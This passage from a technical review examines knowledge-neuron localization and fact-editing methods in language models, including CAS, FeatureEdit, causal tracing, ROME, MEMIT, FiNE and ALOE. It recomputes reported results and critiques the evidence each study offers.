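This holds when $p$ is above about 0.51, so the neuron must appear for slightly more than half of the wordings. Dai and colleagues started from a cutoff of 70%. Unlike theirs, the CAS cutoff falls when no neuron scores well on most wordings, so the method can still select neurons for inconsistent facts.

Chen and colleagues present the method's success as validation of the query localization (QL) assumption, but the method improves on $\mathcal{N}_i$ by favoring neurons that depend less on the query. If the wordings of an inconsistent fact had no important neurons in common, editing a small set of shared neurons could not affect many of those wordings. In LLaMA3-8b, however, CAS raises generalization under erasure from 0.04 to 0.30 while perplexity rises by only 9%. This suggests that the wordings of many inconsistent facts do share some important neurons.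 That is compatible with the QL assumption, but a defender of the older assumption could cite the same result.

The most useful missing baseline is a refined set of neurons like Dai and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues used a similar set when they suppressed and enhanced neurons, but not in the editing experiments. Without that baseline, readers can't tell whether CAS improves on the procedure already based on the older assumption.

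The comparison with $\mathcal{N}_i$ is also uneven, because CAS uses every wording of the fact and $\mathcal{N}_i$ uses only one. The researchers describe no held-out wordings, so CAS seems to choose its neurons with the same wordings on which the edit is later tested. A fairer test would choose the neurons with half of the wordings and measure generalization on the other half. Chen and colleagues say their supplementary materials include the code and data, so this should be fairly easy to try.

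The method also doesn't modify attention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it mainly uses the link between queries and neurons, and they suggest adding attention in future work. The editing results therefore don't test their claim that attention selects the neurons.

### How large the improvement is

The paper reports gains of 8% and 9% over the two baselines for erasure in LLaMA3-8b. These are percentage points in the average of reliability, generalization and locality, which is 0.51 for CAS, 0.43 for $\mathcal{N}_i$ and 0.42 for $\mathcal{N}_u$. For facts that the model knows, an erasure that changed nothing would still average 0.33, because it would score 0 on reliability and generalization but 1 on locality. $\mathcal{N}_i$ is about 9 points better than doing nothing, and CAS is about 17 points better.

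Some of the printed averages are wrong. In the paper's first table of editing results, the average for erasing $\mathcal{N}_u$ for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b is 0.49, although the three metrics average 0.42. The same table has 0.42 for LLaMA2-7b, where the correct figure is 0.47. The table that adds CAS has the right averages in both places. For updates to $\mathcal{N}_u$ for consistent facts in LLaMA2-7b, both tables print 0.68 instead of 0.58. Recalculating the averages for inconsistent facts from the three metrics gives:

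| Model | Edit | $\mathcal{N}_i$ | $\mathcal{N}_u$ | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Erasure | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| GPT-2 | Update | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA2-7b | Erasure | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA2-7b | Update | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA3-8b | Erasure | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA3-8b | Update | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

CAS beats $\mathcal{N}_i$ in all six rows, by 5 to 10 points. Its largest gain over $\mathcal{N}_u$ is the 9 points that the paper highlights, and its other gains are about 2 to 3 points. In GPT-2, $\mathcal{N}_u$ has the higher average for both kinds of edit, and $\mathcal{N}_u$ has higher generalization than CAS in every row. For consistent facts, $\mathcal{N}_u$ has a higher average than CAS in four of the six combinations of model and edit.

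Perplexity, which the average leaves out, is the better argument for CAS. For inconsistent facts, editing $\mathcal{N}_u$ raises perplexity by 93% to 202%, a loss in text prediction that few people would accept to correct one fact. CAS raises it by 6% to 20%.

In the two case studies, Chen and colleagues change Ahlhaus from mayor to general and Suleiman I from shah to sultan. After they edit $\mathcal{N}_u$, the model gives a rambling answer in which Ahlhaus has been an army inspector, a naval inspector and the mayor of two cities. After the CAS edit, it describes him as a general. But editing $\mathcal{N}_i$ works here too, because the example uses the wording that the researchers edited. The Suleiman case is also ambiguous, because after the CAS edit the model describes him as the tenth sultan of the Ottoman Empire, which is true of a more famous Suleiman I. The edit may have made the model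 switch to facts it had already learned about that other Suleiman.

Chen and colleagues also edited 100 randomly chosen facts in a row in LLaMA3-8b, and repeated this five times. CAS again had much higher generalization than $\mathcal{N}_i$, 0.41 against 0.08, and higher reliability, 0.45 against 0.32. Perplexity rose by 29% with CAS and 37% with $\mathcal{N}_i$. Locality was lower with CAS, 0.39 against 0.48. The model edited with CAS therefore changed its answer to about 61% of the unrelated queries, which would rule out most practical uses. The results also varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation for CAS's reliability was 0.22, about four times what random sampling of 100 facts would produce alone. The researchers don't state whether these edits were erasures or updates, and they did not include $\mathcal{N}_u$.

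### From neurons to features

Four of the five authors soon moved to a different unit of analysis. In February 2025, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, argued that neurons are a poor unit for studying facts because one neuron often responds to many unrelated facts. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few active units from a much larger set. Researchers call these units features. For a vector of activity $h$, the autoencoder computes the features $f$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

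$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalizes the number of active features.

The experiments use Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which already had autoencoders for every layer. The researchers selected the features whose activation exceeded 0.3 times the maximum and set them to zero. Zeroing features taken from the model's activity just after each MLP lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice the drop from zeroing knowledge neurons.

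The comparison favors features, though. To remove a feature, the researchers replace the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is never perfect, so some of the drop may come from reconstruction errors. They describe no control that reconstructs the activity without removing anything. The activity after an MLP also includes contributions from earlier layers and attention, so removing features there can remove much more than removing MLP neurons does.

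FeatureEdit, the editing method in "Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished?", translates features back into weights. For each selected feature, it sets that feature to 1 and all others to 0, then runs the result through the decoder to get the feature's pattern in the layer's activity. It finds the positions where this pattern exceeds 0.1 in magnitude and zeroes the corresponding weights in the MLP's second matrix, whose rows or columns the neurons add to the output. The paper describes this as more precise than removing whole neurons, but calls the translation suboptimal. Its formulas also use the feature's number to pick a row of that matrix, which has far fewer rows than there are features, so it is unclear exactly which weights the method changes.

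To test FeatureEdit, the researchers created 1,500 synthetic private facts, divided equally between phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses, with six wordings each. They trained the models on these facts and then erased the facts. FeatureEdit scored about 0.8 on reliability and 0.7 on generalization, compared with about 0.65 and 0.25 for editing neurons. It also had higher locality, about 0.7 against 0.2, and changed perplexity less, by about 10% against 30%. The researchers chose the neurons with their own 2024 attribution method and don't describe a consistency step, so the results don't show whether features would beat CAS.

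The gap between reliability and generalization is about 40 points for neurons and 10 for features, which suggests that some of the dependence on wording comes from using neurons as the unit. But the gap could also be smaller for features because they represent phone numbers in general. Removing such a feature would make the model fail on every wording of a question about Alice's number, and on questions about everyone else's number too. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues found that feature activity rose with the share of facts from five chosen relations. This shows that features distinguish kinds of facts, but not that they distinguish one person's details from another's. To rule out a general phone-number feature, one would have to erase Alice's number and check that the model can still give Bob's.

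## How the findings bear on ROME and MEMIT

The low overlap between knowledge neurons does not refute ROME and MEMIT, two widely used methods for editing facts in language models. Both change the weight matrix of a whole layer, so neither needs the same few neurons to matter for every wording. Chen and colleagues call them "KN-inspired" and cite their success as support for knowledge neurons, but do not compare their own method with either. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) poses a more direct challenge, having found that the technique ROME uses to locate facts barely predicts which layer is best to edit.

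### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which internal states matter most when a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its state at every position and layer.
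2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one state $h$ from the clean run, then let the model continue.

If $P_*(o)$ is the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run, the effect of restoring $h$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

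Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer.

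Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers add stored information about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention then carries this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

### ROME's weight update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one MLP's second matrix, $W$, which turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values, so that $Wk \approx v$. A key is the layer's whole pattern of activations, which may involve thousands of neurons.

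Suppose the edit should make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. To get the key $k_*$, the researchers place 50 short random texts before "The Space Needle" and average the activations at the name's last token. Without changing any weights yet, they then use gradient descent to find an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.

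The last step changes $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarizes which keys normally occur, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, as intended. The added matrix is a single column times a single row, which is what "rank one" means. For any other key $k$, the output moves by a fraction of the full change:

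$$s(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

This fraction is 1 for the Space Needle's own key and should be near 0 for unrelated ones.

### MEMIT's extension to many facts

In Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, largely the same team extended the method to thousands of facts at once. MEMIT puts the keys of the new facts in a matrix $K_1$ and the desired values in $M_1$. It then picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on old and new facts together:

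$$W_1 = W_0 + R K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1$$

$R$ is the error that the old weights $W_0$ make on the new facts. $C_0$ represents the old keys. Because nobody can observe those keys directly, the researchers estimate $C_0$ from sample text and multiply the estimate by a constant, typically 15,000, that controls how strongly the update protects existing associations.

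For a single fact with key $k$, this formula gives a weaker version of ROME's update. With $q = k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k$, the output moves only $q/(1+q)$ of the way to the target, whereas ROME moves it all the way. Meng and colleagues think this is probably why ROME handles rewordings better when there are only a few edits.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It first finds the state that layer 8 should produce at the subject's last token. The edit to layer 3 then closes a sixth of the gap between the current state and that target, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8 closes the rest. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 98.9% of edited prompts and 88.6% of rewordings. When ROME applied the edits one at a time, both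 figures were about 50%.

### How ROME differs from editing knowledge neurons

Knowledge-neuron editing zeroes the output weights of a few neurons or adds word embeddings to them. ROME can change the output weights of every neuron in a layer, and it computes the vector to write by optimization. ROME also acts at the subject's position instead of at the blank. Meng and colleagues contrast their view of the layer as one memory with the view that each neuron is a separate entry.

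They also used their CounterFact dataset to compare ROME with Dai and colleagues' editing method. The dataset consists of false statements to insert, such as one that puts the Space Needle in a different city. The table gives the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The columns for edited prompts and rewordings show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The column for similar subjects shows how often the true answer remained more probable for subjects that the edit should not affect. The score is the harmonic mean of the three.

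| Method | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Similar subjects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Editing knowledge neurons barely changed the model, even by this lenient standard, which only requires the new answer to score higher than the old one. ROME doesn't select knowledge neurons, and the method that does select them failed in the same experiment, so it would be odd to count ROME's success as evidence for them.

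Low overlap between the neurons used for two wordings of a fact also doesn't show that the fact moves from layer to layer, because the different neurons can be in the same layers.

### Why ROME can survive rewording

GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the state at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. "Suleiman I, who has the position of" and "Suleiman I, who holds the position of" are identical up to the end of the name, so they produce the same state there in every layer, and therefore the same ROME key. This is also true of the two wordings about Christoph Ahlhaus. Chen and colleagues' heatmaps for those wordings differ, but the differences can only arise after the name.

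The model still has to extract the right answer from the subject's state, and the rest of the wording can affect that. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) traced the features that contributed most to answers in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. About half were at the last token of the prompt, and over 75% were at either that token or the last token of the subject. Knowledge-neuron methods and ROME may therefore target different stages of the same process.

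The key can change when the text before the subject changes, as it does between "Ireland's capital is" and "The capital of Ireland is". ROME allows for this by averaging the key over random openings. The rewordings in CounterFact include unrelated text before the statement, so the score of 96.4% suggests that the keys usually stay similar enough for the edit to work.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* offers some independent support. Its researchers looked for neurons that respond steadily at the end of a name when the text before it varies, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". In Qwen2.5-7B, the steadiest neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of 200 people, places and other entities. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 lowered a measure of recall about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at almost 1. Of the 200 neurons,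 131 passed a test of this kind.

These neurons are consistent across relations, but they don't identify entities perfectly. One neuron ranked first for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another ranked first for both Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, which suggests that some of these neurons respond partly to the word itself.

Reversing a statement is a bigger problem for ROME and MEMIT. Meng and colleagues give the example of "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". The keys differ because the subject is Tim Cook in the first and Apple in the second. After an edit that gives Tim Cook a new job, the model can still name him when asked who runs Apple. Written as triples, the two statements are separate facts and each needs its own edit, although a person would normally learn both together.

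### The cost of using the subject as the key

The property that makes ROME's edits hold when a prompt is reworded also makes them spread to other facts about the same subject. "Ireland's capital is" and "Ireland's currency is" have the same key at "Ireland", so an edit to the capital also changes the information available for completing the currency prompt.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, found that this causes serious errors. After they used ROME to change the actor Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher in LLaMA-2, the model gave her birthplace as a Czech town instead of Seattle.

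Their alternative, FiNE, goes back to editing single neurons but optimizes the edits. It scores each neuron by multiplying its activation at the end of the prompt by how strongly its output weights favor the answer. It then picks about 20 neurons and optimizes a vector to add to each one's output weights. In LLaMA-2, this changes about 97,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME. The table shows their results for LLaMA-3-8B, in percent.

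| Method | Edited prompts | Subject under another name | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.1 | 23.1 | – |
| Knowledge neurons | 17.1 | 18.1 | 82.6 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 |
| MEMIT | 99.1 | 72.6 | 39.5 |
| FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

The knowledge neurons method's high score in the last column means little because the method rarely makes the edit. ROME scores lower when the subject is called by another name, which fits the argument about keys, since a new name can produce a new key.

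FiNE has a real advantage on other facts about the subject, but the test suits it. When Pan and colleagues looked for neurons behind the actor Pooja Hegde's Indian citizenship, they found ones that favor words such as "India", "Delhi" and "Mumbai". Editing those neurons could easily affect what the model says about other people from India. Their test of unrelated facts would mostly miss such errors, because at most 0.9% of its prompts involve a different subject. CounterFact tests similar subjects but not other facts about the same subject, so it misses the errors that ROME is likely to make.

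FiNE also helps explain why editing knowledge neurons works so badly. An earlier version of *Precise Localization of Memories* reports a test on GPT-J that wrote optimized vectors to the same knowledge neurons instead of adding word embeddings. Success on the edited prompts rose from 18.1% to 66.6%. Much of the original failure therefore came from adding word embeddings, which is also how Chen and colleagues update facts. Their low reliability scores may be due more to that rule than to their choice of neurons.

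When Pan and colleagues replaced FiNE's chosen neurons with random ones, success on the edited prompts was still 85.6% in GPT-J and 100% in LLaMA-3. When the prompt used another name for the subject, success in LLaMA-3 fell from 89.6% to 79.0%. So an edit can succeed on its own prompt with almost any choice of neurons, but the choice affects how well the edit carries over to other prompts.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

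Hase and colleagues tested whether it is best to edit a fact in the layer where the model stores it. If it is, edits should work better at layers that matter more for the fact, as measured by causal tracing. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, then used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers.

Tracing results did not predict edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

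The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last. Much of the variance probably comes from edits failing at that layer, so little was left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they tested rewordings and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods, including MEMIT and fine-tuning. They also tried five kinds of edit, including erasure, where knowing a fact's location should be especially useful. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance.

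Meng and colleagues had reported a seemingly opposite result. When they tried ROME at different layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL, edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Generalization peaked at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15.

The two results are compatible because Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual ones. Tracing can identify a good region to edit in general without showing where to edit a particular fact. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the importance of the subject's last token. Their result also fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact, since an edit at one layer could then override information from another.

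Causal tracing may not find the best default layer to edit either. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports better edits from layers chosen with gradients than from layers chosen by causal tracing, in models including LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a fact was stored before the edit. This weakens both the argument that ROME's success supports knowledge neurons and Chen and colleagues' claim that their own editing results validate the query localization assumption.

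The same doubt applies to unlearning. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on methods that restrict changes to selected parameters, and found no fixed set of parameters that must be changed to remove knowledge effectively. If many changes can suppress an answer, finding one that works does not show where the knowledge was stored.

A better test needs facts whose location researchers know in advance. *LACUNA* (2026) provides such facts by choosing which parameters will hold certain information before the model is trained on the data. The paper notes that using an attribution method to define the right location would be circular, because other methods would then be judged only by whether they agree with that method.

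### Deciding where an edit applies

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) divides editing into a write problem (what to add to the model's state) and an address problem (when to add it). In ROME, $v_*$ solves the write problem and the fraction $s(k)$ acts as the address. Because $s(k)$ depends on the state at the subject, the edit can cover many wordings but can also affect unrelated questions about the same subject.

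ALOE learns an address for each edit from rewordings that should trigger it and from questions about the same subject that should not. A gate inside one MLP layer adds the new information only when the model's state matches the address. The researchers tested ALOE with 839 to 1,301 edits in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. ALOE succeeded on 95.5% to 99.9% of edited prompts and left at least 98.1% of unrelated answers unchanged, but it worked on only 21.7% to 47.2% of rewordings. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the average gate value was 0.86 for the original requests and 0.06 for rewordings, so most rewordings didn't activate the edit.

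ROME and MEMIT also lose much of their robustness to rewording when they make many edits to newer models. Li and colleagues found that ROME, on Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 97.9% of edited CounterFact prompts but only 57.1% of rewordings, and left at most about 20% of unrelated answers unchanged. In *Moir* (2026), MEMIT made 2,000 edits to the same model in one batch and scored 0.91 on the edited prompts, 0.52 on generalization and 0.46 on specificity. An identical key at the subject can help a single edit hold under some rewordings, but it does not stop thousands of edits from interfering with one another.
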